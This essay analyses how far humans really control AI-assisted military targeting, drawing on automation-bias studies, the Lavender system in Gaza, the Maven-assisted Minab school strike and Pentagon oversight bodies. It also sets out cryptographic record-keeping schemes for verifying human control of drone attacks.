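In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for operators might therefore do more harm than good, but the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training.

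In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people decide in a simulation whether to fire on targets that might be civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

These results do not necessarily contradict those from Tel Aviv. The students got feedback after every rectangle, which probably made them trust their own perception, whereas the drone images were ambiguous and the robot seemed well informed. Neither experiment can show how soldiers behave. Training could make soldiers more critical, but rank and habits of obedience could make it harder for them to reject a target sent by a headquarters.

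### Human approval in Gaza

In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a study for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that Israel and the United States both formally keep a human in the loop, but that automation bias, poor training, opaque software and rewards for producing many targets make real control unlikely. Their evidence on Gaza is second-hand, mainly from investigative journalism and legal commentary.

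The most specific account of review times is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would mean up to 3,700 people marked by mistake.

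The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described its systems as tools that help analysts combine intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. This official statement directly conflicts with what anonymous officers said.

The ResQu score could help settle it if the military released the approval records. In the earlier example, where the machine labels 30 per cent of objects as targets, a reviewer who refused 2 per cent of those and never added any would score about 0.05. That score would fit the officer's account, but it would also fit careful reviewers and an excellent system. Outsiders would need to know how long the reviews took and how many errors the reviewers caught.

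### Human approval in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. Cole and Wilkinson discussed this strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines over 150 data sources for planning attacks. After three weeks, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

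Published figures on the speed of this work describe different tasks. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That figure covers whole lists, so it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular target. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had planned twice as many targets in two weeks as 50 to 100 people had planned in six months for the 2003 Iraq war. He put the 2003 total at about a thousand. If that one person worked 12 hours a day, they would have had about 5 minutes for each of the 2,000 targets. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have reviewed the same targets.

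Reviewers may have had much longer to examine the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and other people familiar with the campaign, who said that the site was probably on a list US forces had compiled over decades, and that people would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anybody did.

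According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, people had classified the school as a military compound years before it became a target and never corrected the entry. One analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old entry then went into Maven, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The software may have helped to move the school up the target list, but it apparently did not add the school to the list. This account does not support Küsters and Conradie's earlier claim, made in April, that Claude, the Anthropic AI model then built into Maven, had almost certainly identified the school as a target.

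The officials, who are involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, also blamed excessive reliance on Maven. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected the software to flag outdated information. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Each side had apparently left the check to the other, much as the developer and the commander did in the water tanker example.

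These details come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a person had verified the target. In October, advisers to the defence secretary were planning to hold back the investigation's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report by early December.

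The most authoritative published finding is from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which on 17 September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. Recklessness is a lower standard than the intent and knowledge that the International Criminal Court normally requires. The mission also reported that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources did not mention this intelligence in their account of the outdated entry.

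The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US government rejected it. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the State Department gave the report no credibility, and a White House spokesperson accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades".

### Would a minimum review time help?

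Küsters and Conradie propose that nobody should be able to act on an AI recommendation until a minimum review period has passed. They also want better training and software that shows operators its reasoning. They argue that there was enough time for a review before both the Minab strike and the errors in Gaza. This seems right for a building that had stood in the same place for years, though a fixed delay would be useless against an incoming missile.

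A waiting period is easy to check from timestamps, which would suit the kind of analysis Koch wants, but it guarantees only that time has passed. If Albergotti's sources are right, the people reviewing the school had at least a day. They needed a recent satellite image or an internet search more than another hour with the same database entry. The ResQu model also implies that people add little when their information comes from the machine they are supposed to check.

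A proper review would not need many staff. Spending 10 minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Before the war, the Pentagon had cut its specialists in preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, who would have needed 21 working days to review the first day's targets at that rate. Nobody from these teams looked at the school before the strike.

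## What the public can check when much is secret

Most of what outsiders know about how the school in Minab became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Journalists can compare these accounts with one another, but not with the targeting database or the reviewers' logs. Koch's proposal would give the public an official analysis, ideally before anyone had died. Its value would depend on whether people could also check it.

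### Reading an analysis and testing it

Knowing that a review took place is of little use to the public if they can't judge its reasoning. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025, he cited a "comprehensive internal review". According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, he refused to give Congress any study or analysis that would justify the cuts.

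An analysis can be visible and transparent even though outsiders cannot verify its main claim. Suppose a ministry publishes a 60-page report on an armed drone. Testers tried the abort command 3,000 times under 100 sets of conditions without a failure, and the ministry concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. The report includes the formula, the assumptions and the software version, so a statistician could confirm the calculation. But every number comes from the project, so the statistician could not tell whether the trials took place or whether testers discarded awkward results as equipment faults. Nor could the statistician tell whether the drones in service run the version that passed.

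An auditor who arrives unannounced, picks a drone from the hangar and orders it to abort a practice attack learns whether the command works, even if the manufacturer refuses to explain the software. But without an explanation, the auditor has little idea what the drone would do in untested conditions.

A claim that only auditors with security clearances can test is verifiable in one sense, because those auditors are outside the project. But citizens who read an auditor's verdict have not tested the claim themselves; they rely on the auditor's word instead of the project's. Koch's phrase "publicly visible, transparent, and verifiable" could mean that any citizen can test the claims, or that someone citizens have good reason to trust can test them. For most claims about weapons, only the second is realistic.

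### Four kinds of claim

How much outsiders can check depends on what a project claims.

| Claim | Example | What would verify it | Who could check | What could be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Someone outside the developer approved version 4.3 | Signed and dated records, interviews | Parliament, a cleared auditor, citizens in part | Who must approve, how often they refused and when |
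| Design | The drone cannot attack outside its permitted area | Source code and the drone itself | A cleared auditor with engineers, perhaps an allied buyer | That the limit exists and who checked it, but not how to defeat it |
| Test results | The abort worked in all 3,000 trials | Raw data and repeat trials | A cleared auditor | Software version, numbers of trials and failures, but not the conditions that cause failures |
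| Actual use | The strike hit a missile launcher | Logs, footage and evidence from the site | A cleared auditor, often journalists or the state under attack | Date, place, deaths and cause, perhaps after a delay |

Process claims are the easiest to publish because an enemy gains almost nothing from knowing which office approves updates. They are also the weakest evidence that a weapon is controllable. In the water tanker example, the certifier followed the proper procedure but read only the summary before approving the update.

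Claims about a weapon's design are hard for other states to check. *Taming the Killer Robot*, by Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, uses this as one argument against banning autonomous weapons. It argues that arbiters could hardly verify whether a weapon is autonomous unless the military deploying it gave them a high level of technical access. The same problem affects a government's promise that a person approves every attack. Two drones that look identical may differ in a single software setting, and the government could change that setting after the inspectors leave. An ally that buys the drone might get to see the code, but would have little reason to publish what it found.

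Auditors could check test results by repeating a random sample of the 3,000 trials. Suppose the project reports no failures but the true failure rate is 5 per cent. If the auditors repeat 60 trials, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95^60). If the true rate is 1 per cent, the chance is only 45 per cent. A small audit can therefore expose gross misreporting, but it cannot confirm a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

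The auditors would also have to decide how much detail to publish. The overall failure rate could obscure a serious weakness in one of the 100 sets of conditions, but an enemy could use a full breakdown to learn which conditions to create. The auditors could publish the number of sets in which the drone did not meet the required standard and keep the list secret.

Unlike other claims, claims about actual use can be checked against evidence the government does not control. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike" against a suspected bomber. The New York Times used security camera footage and interviews to show that the driver was an aid worker who had been loading water containers, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks. Reporters could establish whom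 the missile had hit but not what each person in the chain of command had known, and the Air Force kept most of its investigation classified.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare that they develop or acquire, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject a weapon or attach conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests that the conditions for AI might include purely defensive use, stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control at all times. An analysis of controllability would need the same information about how a weapon will be used.

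More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but outsiders know of fewer than 20 countries that carry out reviews. The treaty does not specify who should do them. Some states have standing committees, while others could leave the job to a single ministry official or even a commander in the field. Buchan reports that states tend to conduct the reviews in secret and often classify the results.

Some governments explain their procedures for reviewing weapons. Australia published a guide in 2024 and has convened expert meetings on the subject. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third meeting. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures to build confidence. Outsiders can therefore learn how some countries intend to review weapons, but for a particular drone they usually have to trust that a review took place, that the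 reviewer understood the software and that commanders obey the conditions.

The public may not know whether a system needs a review. Buchan argues that targeting software such as Israel's Lavender is a means of warfare, and so needs one, even though people make the final decision. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. That policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so software like Maven might not get a review. There is also disagreement about when updates need a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, whereas Australia's guide extends the review over an autonomous weapon's whole life.

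If states published the conditions that their reviews place on a system's use, outsiders could compare them with how the system is used in war. For example, if a system permitted only to defend ships against missiles struck a truck, outsiders could easily tell that the rule had been broken. Some conditions would have to stay secret, because publishing a ban on use in heavy rain, for instance, would show an enemy when to attack.

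### The Pentagon's test office

The public has learned far more from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983. The office approves test plans, judges whether the tests were good enough and reports to Congress every year on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress added live-fire tests to its duties in 1986, after allegations that the Army had misrepresented how well its Bradley armoured vehicle performed.

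DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows how much such an office can publish. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It had enough data to rate the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36 per cent) effective, compared with 53 per cent of systems over the previous nine years. The drop may be chance, since even at the earlier rate, four or fewer of 11 systems would be rated effective about one time in five.

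The office also published general reasons for its criticism. Forces had put some systems into service early without operational testing. In other cases, testers examined a system that did not represent the one in the field, which is one of the doubts the statistician could not resolve about the drone. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim by Galliott and colleagues that democracies' armed forces test new capabilities thoroughly before adopting them.

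Readers of the annual reports learn the verdicts and the kinds of problem behind them, but they have to trust the office's account of classified data and its choice of which programmes to examine.

Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The order limited the office to 46 people, including military staff. By January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts. GAO also found that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had ended, finished testing or merged, but the office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

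The office's staff told GAO that they had to cover fields they did not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported gaps especially in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office therefore has less expertise to judge whether an abort command would reach a weapon in combat. It also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for developing weapons. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, although it did not identify a case of this. Because the office publishes no criticism of programmes it never examines, readers could mistake a shorter report for evidence that weapons have fewer problems.

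On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, closed 25 years of unclassified annual reports to the public. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), readers now need a Pentagon identity card, which requires an FBI background check. On 17 August the watchdog group POGO found that anyone with the direct addresses could still open the files, and published copies. The Pentagon does not seem to have restored public access by early December.

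Congress had tried to prevent this. After the Pentagon moved many performance details from an earlier edition into a restricted version, as Breaking Defense reported, lawmakers passed a provision in December 2022 that reiterated the importance of keeping the reports public. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes online publication as a legal obligation, but such an obligation evidently does little for the public if nobody enforces it.

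The closure also affected the list of programmes under oversight. According to Warren's office, the Pentagon told her in August 2025 that the list contained 251 programmes, and two days later the test office removed 94 of them from its website. Outsiders could notice the change because the list was public. Publishing such a list is one of the least risky forms of transparency because it reveals nothing about how any weapon fails.

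### Reports to Congress on autonomous weapons

US law also requires a yearly report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon must list the weapons senior officials have approved under Directive 3000.09, the review waivers they have granted, and the systems still under review, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The first report was due by 31 December 2025. It is unclear whether Congress received it on time or whether any of it is public.

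A later law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, describe the system and state how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Being unclassified does not guarantee that citizens will see the notice, since the test reports were unclassified too.

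Even a complete list of approved weapons would leave out important systems, probably including defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review and weapons that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous. An empty list could mean that the United States has no autonomous weapons or that it has put them all in other categories. Members of Congress can ask which explanation is right, but the public has to trust that they asked and understood the answer.

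### Auditors and the Bundestag

Audit offices can publish their disagreements with the military in full. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an audit that compared the Pentagon's rules for testing weapons with the practices of leading companies. GAO made 13 recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers and continuous input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO stood by all 13 and published the Pentagon's responses, so readers can judge both positions. But the audit covered policies and programme documents, so readers cannot learn from it whether an operator can control a particular drone.

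Officials can also stop an auditor from publishing its findings. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it "Controlled Unclassified Information". According to The Straits Times, this was the first time that had happened since GAO began those assessments more than 20 years ago.

In Germany, the Bundestag's budget committee has had to approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million for decades before the ministry signs them. Deputies can refuse the money until they get an answer, which gives them more power than any auditor. But the papers they receive deal mainly with need, cost and schedule, and the committee normally meets behind closed doors. The public usually learns that the committee approved a contract and roughly what it will cost, but can't check whether anyone asked if an operator can stop the weapon.

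The Bundestag's defence committee also normally meets in private, but a quarter of its members can force it to become a committee of inquiry. A large enough opposition therefore does not need the governing parties' consent. In 2013 the committee investigated Euro Hawk, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. The defence ministry had spent more than half a billion euros on the project before abandoning it, having concluded that certifying the aircraft for European airspace would cost too much. The inquiry showed that officials had known about the certification problem for years.

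Germany's federal audit office had looked into the project earlier. The ministry reportedly blacked out parts of the files it handed over, citing confidentiality agreements with American partners. Such agreements could make it much harder to check any multinational weapon, because each partner can claim to be protecting another's secrets.

### Inquiries after something has gone wrong

Inquiries into accidents and civilian deaths often give outsiders the most detailed account of how people and machines worked together. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Six months later, US Central Command released more than 3,000 pages of its investigation, with many passages blacked out. The crew had mistaken the hospital for another building, and an onboard fault had kept the aircraft from transmitting video.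 Readers could follow the sequence of errors, but had to trust the military's choice of witnesses and deletions. MSF had asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

Britain has published inquiries into several crashes of its Watchkeeper drone, also with deletions. They explain how software, weather and crew decisions contributed to the losses. These inquiries are better evidence of whether people can control a drone than a summary of successful tests, because they show what happened when control failed, but they are only available after an aircraft has been lost.

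Near misses could provide similar evidence with less harm. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that the House's draft would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents across the Pentagon, including those during testing. Outsiders would benefit only if the Pentagon published some of the results, such as how often operators tried and failed to stop a system.

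All these inquiries depend on a government's willingness to publish. A delay like the one over the Minab report can protect an investigation, a source or an election campaign, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

### Would publication help the enemy?

Some secrecy is necessary. If a published analysis included the jammer strength needed to cut a drone's radio link, an enemy would know what to buy. When the Pentagon closed the test reports, it warned more broadly that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. One report might mention a weak antenna, another a delayed repair and a third the unit that flies the aircraft. Together, these facts could show an adversary where to attack, even if each is harmless alone.

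This is a reasonable concern about future reports, especially now that AI can search thousands of documents quickly, but it is a poor reason to close the old ones, which foreign intelligence services had up to 25 years to copy. The argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any fact could be part of a profile, including a weapon's price or its manufacturer's name. A ministry could use the argument to withhold almost everything.

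Independent checkers with security clearances could read the secret evidence and publish their conclusions. For the drone, they might write: "We selected and observed 500 trials of version 4.3. The abort met the required standard in 97 of 100 sets of conditions. The ministry has prohibited attacks in the other three, and we will test a repair by June." Crews, commanders and the responsible members of parliament would receive a list of those three sets of conditions. An enemy would learn that the drone has weaknesses, as every weapon does, but not what they are.

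The test office worked roughly this way for decades, making its verdicts public and keeping the details classified. Its record is good evidence that a military can publish unflattering conclusions and remain formidable, though an enemy may have learned something useful from them.

Published conclusions can reveal too much. If the ministry bans a drone from operating in three secret sets of conditions and the drone then disappears from the Baltic every winter, an enemy can guess one of them. The checkers could delay publication until engineers have fixed the fault, but they would need a deadline so that an embarrassing fault could not stay secret for years while listed as under repair. Somebody outside the project should also decide what to remove before publication, because officials can use secrecy to hide mistakes from voters as well as weaknesses from the enemy. Publishing a cryptographic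 commitment, a short code computed from a secret record, could later help show that nobody had changed the record.

### What makes a checker independent

Citizens would have to rely on the checkers' word, so they need reasons to believe it. One reason would be that the people being checked did not choose the checkers and cannot dismiss them. The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term and works for Congress, not the Pentagon. The director of the test office needs the Senate's approval but reports to the defence secretary. An Article 36 reviewer may be an official in the ministry that wants the weapon. A panel founded by a weapon's developers, like the FCAS working group, gives citizens less reason to believe it, however honest its members are.

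A checker's budget can matter more than its formal status. Hegseth could weaken the test office without overruling any of its verdicts. Besides the staff cuts, the office lost nearly 80 per cent of its budget, Military Times reports. Hegseth said the changes would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. In the letter to him, Warren's office cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the test office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system. Whichever explanation is right, other checkers now know that a defence secretary can make such cuts. A budget that parliament sets several years in advance would offer some protection.

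Checkers also need access that does not depend on the project team's goodwill. They should be able to read raw data, interview engineers without their managers present, choose which trials to repeat and arrive without warning. Practical obstacles can block access as effectively as a refusal. GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the test office's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database. A shortage of secure rooms made it harder for the staff to work on classified programmes.

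Access is of little use to people who cannot understand what they see. Buchan notes that lawyers who review AI weapons have to work closely with technical experts and may need to consult the manufacturer. If only the manufacturer's engineers can explain the software, the reviewer still has to trust the project's own account. Independent checkers therefore need their own engineers, who must be willing to work for less than a defence company or an AI laboratory would pay them.

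Finally, checkers must be able to publish disagreements, including those among themselves. Suppose a panel of five votes three to two that a drone is controllable. If it publishes only the result, readers will think the experts agreed. Publishing the vote would not help an enemy, and the two dissenters could usually explain their general reasons without revealing a secret. When the Bundestag's defence committee investigated the 2009 Kunduz air strike, the opposition parties published their own conclusions alongside the majority's. The test office's annual report likewise includes comments by the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, who may disagree with the office about their weapons.

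A checker's right to publish has to hold even when the ministry objects, as GAO's blocked F-35 report shows. The ministry could have a fixed period, such as 60 days, to request deletions, and a judge or a parliamentary committee could decide any dispute. Citizens could not inspect the secret annex, but they could find out whether a checker had ever published a finding that the ministry disliked, and what happened to the checker's budget afterwards.

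## Secure records that could prove human control

Codes that seal secret records could also back up a government's promise that a person decides on every attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out a scheme for this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

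Inspectors could check a complete ban on armed drones fairly easily, because bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings are visible. But Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that about 40 countries own armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up soon. A ban on autonomous attacks alone would leave remotely operated drones in service, and these may differ from autonomous ones only in software, which their owner can change after an inspection. A drone without a radio link is probably autonomous, but a radio on board does not prove that anyone uses it. Armed forces are also unlikely to let foreigners read the control software.

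Under the approach Gubrud (2014) suggests in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a state would only have to prove that a person controlled each attack its drones carried out, not that the drones lack an autonomous mode.

### What the scheme records

Suppose an operator at a ground station fires a missile from a drone at a truck. The console stores the video and other data shown on the operator's screen, the commands, and a second video of the console and the operator's hands. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both might carry these codes on physical keys, and the weapon would not work without these keys. In the 2024 version, the recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to fire. The drone separately records the launch and its time.

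The console has a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection. This device computes a short code from the console's record and stores it with the time of the command. The console then sends both to a second glass box on the drone, which has stored its own code and time for the launch.

| Item | Who holds it | When the treaty organisation gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Both videos, commands and identity codes | The state | Months later, if it asks |
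| The drone's data on the launch | The state | Months later, if it asks |
| Short codes and times | The glass boxes | At the next inspection or download |

Inspectors can compare the time of the operator's command with the time the missile left. A command given at 14:03:10 could have caused a launch at 14:03:12, but not one at 14:03:09. This comparison works only if the two clocks agree closely. The console's code on the drone also shows that the console and the drone were in contact.

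In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that inspectors collect the codes on site. Altmann's later version also allows downloads through a secure channel. After some months, probably not much more than a year, the organisation could ask for the original records of particular attacks. It might choose some at random and others because they looked suspicious, for example if a weapon reacted faster than a human could or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could steer. The organisation would then recompute the codes from the original records, and a match with the stored codes would show that nobody had altered the records.

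The public would see none of this at first, and Altmann leaves open whether states would ever show the originals to their own citizens. He and Gubrud also argue that an enemy would learn nothing useful from a leak of the stored codes. That is true of the codes themselves, but the times stored with them would show how often a ground station attacks and at what hours.

Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack need a different arrangement, because the glass box on board would not survive. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before impact, and that the station compute both codes. Inspectors could then no longer compare codes from two separate devices, and a jammer could block the transmission. These weaknesses are serious because many of the drones used in the war in Ukraine destroy themselves when they attack.

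Gubrud and Altmann also say that a commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on recognition software, and must otherwise hold fire. They exempt only defences against incoming munitions that leave too little time for a person to react, and even those need human supervision. Koch would allow much more automation. A drone that hunts radar vehicles for ten minutes without a radio link would break Gubrud and Altmann's rule, however carefully its commander had chosen the area.

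### How a short code seals a record

The codes come from a cryptographic hash function, a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become one such string. The same text always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the string.

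There are more possible files than strings, so some files must share a string. The function is secure as long as nobody can find two that do. Finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 11 trillion years for a machine that made a billion billion attempts per second. A mathematical weakness can make the search much easier. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same string under SHA-1, an older standard. A treaty would therefore need rules for sealing old records again with a newer function before the old one fails.

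A plain hash protects a long video well but not a short record. Suppose a record contains only the minute of an attack, which of 500 operators approved it, and whether the commander was present. For each day, there are 1,440 × 500 × 2 = 1.44 million possible records. An enemy could hash all of them within seconds and see which one matched the published code.

The state can prevent anyone from guessing a record from its hash by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. The state publishes the resulting hash, called a cryptographic commitment, and reveals the record and the random number later. In the meantime, it cannot replace the record with another.

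### Checking 1,024 attacks

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme produces separate codes for every attack. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, reduces any number of codes to one. For four records, A, B, C and D, the state first hashes each record. It then joins the codes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. Hashing those two results together produces the last code, called the root. If anyone alters C, its code changes, and so do the joint code of C and D and the root.

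To show that C is one of the four records, the state hands over C, the code of D and the joint code of A and B. The inspector hashes C, joins the result to the code of D and hashes again, then joins that result to the joint code of A and B and hashes a last time. If the final result equals the published root, C was in the tree. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of A, B or D.

With 1,024 records, the state halves the number of codes ten times to reach the root, because 2^10 = 1,024. Publishing that one code fixes all 1,024 records. To show that record 300 is among them, the state supplies the record, its random number and ten further codes totalling 320 bytes. For one record among a million, it would supply 20 further codes instead of ten. The order in which the codes combine also reveals the record's position, so the state could not pass off record 299 as record 300.

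Suppose that 20 of the 1,024 records are false, perhaps because someone staged the video of the operator, and that inspectors can recognise a false record when they see one. Once the state has published the root, the inspectors pick 100 records at random. The chance that they miss every false one is

(1,004/1,024) × (1,003/1,023) × … × (905/925) ≈ 0.125

They therefore have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking 142 records would raise this to 95 per cent. The inspectors must not choose which records to check until the state has published the root, or the state could prepare convincing records for just those attacks.

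The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspectors recognise only half of the false records they see, the probability of detection falls to about 63 per cent. If only one record is false, the probability is just under 10 per cent, so random checks are better at exposing repeated falsification than a single false record. If the state had left out the 20 attacks instead of falsifying their records, the tree would contain 1,004 genuine records, and inspectors could open all of them and find nothing wrong.

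### What a sealed record leaves open

To find missing records, inspectors need evidence from outside the system. If villagers film a missile strike at 06:40, inspectors can ask for the record of that strike, and a state that cannot produce one would need to explain why. Inspectors could also compare the number of recorded launches with the number of missiles that have left the depots. Both methods work better for large missiles than for small drones that armies use by the thousand.

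A matching code shows that a record has not changed since somebody sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. If a false satellite signal gives the drone the wrong position, the glass box will seal the wrong position. If a database lists a school as a military compound, as the one behind the Minab strike apparently did, the record will preserve what the operator saw. That would help investigators find the cause, but it would not have prevented the strike on the school.

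The records also cannot show that the operator understood the situation. A reviewer who approved targets after 20 seconds each, as an Israeli officer described doing in Gaza, would leave complete records showing human control. Gubrud and Altmann concede that even proving that a particular person gave a command is hard, since an identity code shows whose key was in the console but not who was sitting there. Logging a decision also does not make it fair to blame the person who made it. The records would still help measure control, because they would show how long operators looked at each target, what was on their screens and how often they refused.

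With newer weapons, it is also less clear what counts as the decision. In many drones used in the war in Ukraine, AI takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 90 kilometres an hour, that takes 20 seconds. The record would show that a person chose a vehicle. If the link failed before impact, though, the record might not show whether the software followed that vehicle or switched to another.

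### Evidence from outside and checks on the machine

Altmann's scheme needs the cooperation of the state under suspicion. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that investigators could gather without that cooperation. Sensors near a battlefield might show that weapons reacted faster than a human could. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to unexpected events are unlikely to each have an operator, although drones that only follow programmed routes can look similar. Investigators can also take apart drones that have crashed or been shot down. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly operated alone, and its memory may contain flight logs and images.

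Kallenborn expects this to produce clues more often than proof. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators lack the reference files they have for commercial models. In 2021 a UN report alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used them this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. A sealed record from the operator's console might have settled the matter.

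Mittelsteadt would instead have inspectors examine only the relevant parts of the weapon before use. The subsystem that releases a drone's weapons would become a "verification zone", which inspectors may open. The operating system and other secret parts would remain closed "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that AI controls them. A short program between the zones, called a checkpoint, would let through only permitted instructions. It might accept a target's coordinates from closed navigation software, but accept the command to fire only from the operator's console. Inspectors could read the checkpoint's code much more easily than the whole drone's code.

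This would show who can order a shot, whereas Altmann's records show who did. The main obstacle is that engineers have not built existing weapons this way. Their subsystems depend on one another and may be hard to separate, and Mittelsteadt expects the change to come gradually with new designs. Opening parts of a weapon to inspection also makes it more vulnerable to cyberattack.

Inspectors would then need to know that the software stayed the same after they left. Mittelsteadt suggests storing a hash of the software and comparing it with a new hash at the next visit. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a drone in the hangar runs the version that passed its tests. But legitimate updates also change the hash, so a force that retrains its software each month would need either monthly inspections or inspectors willing to accept changes they hadn't checked.

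Mittelsteadt's other suggestions are less promising. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips, but ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and many phone processors now include AI circuits. A sensor on the drone could monitor the faint radiation that electronics emit when they run a program and look for changes. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. On a weapon, however, ageing circuits and nearby radar jammers would also alter the radiation and could cause many false alarms.

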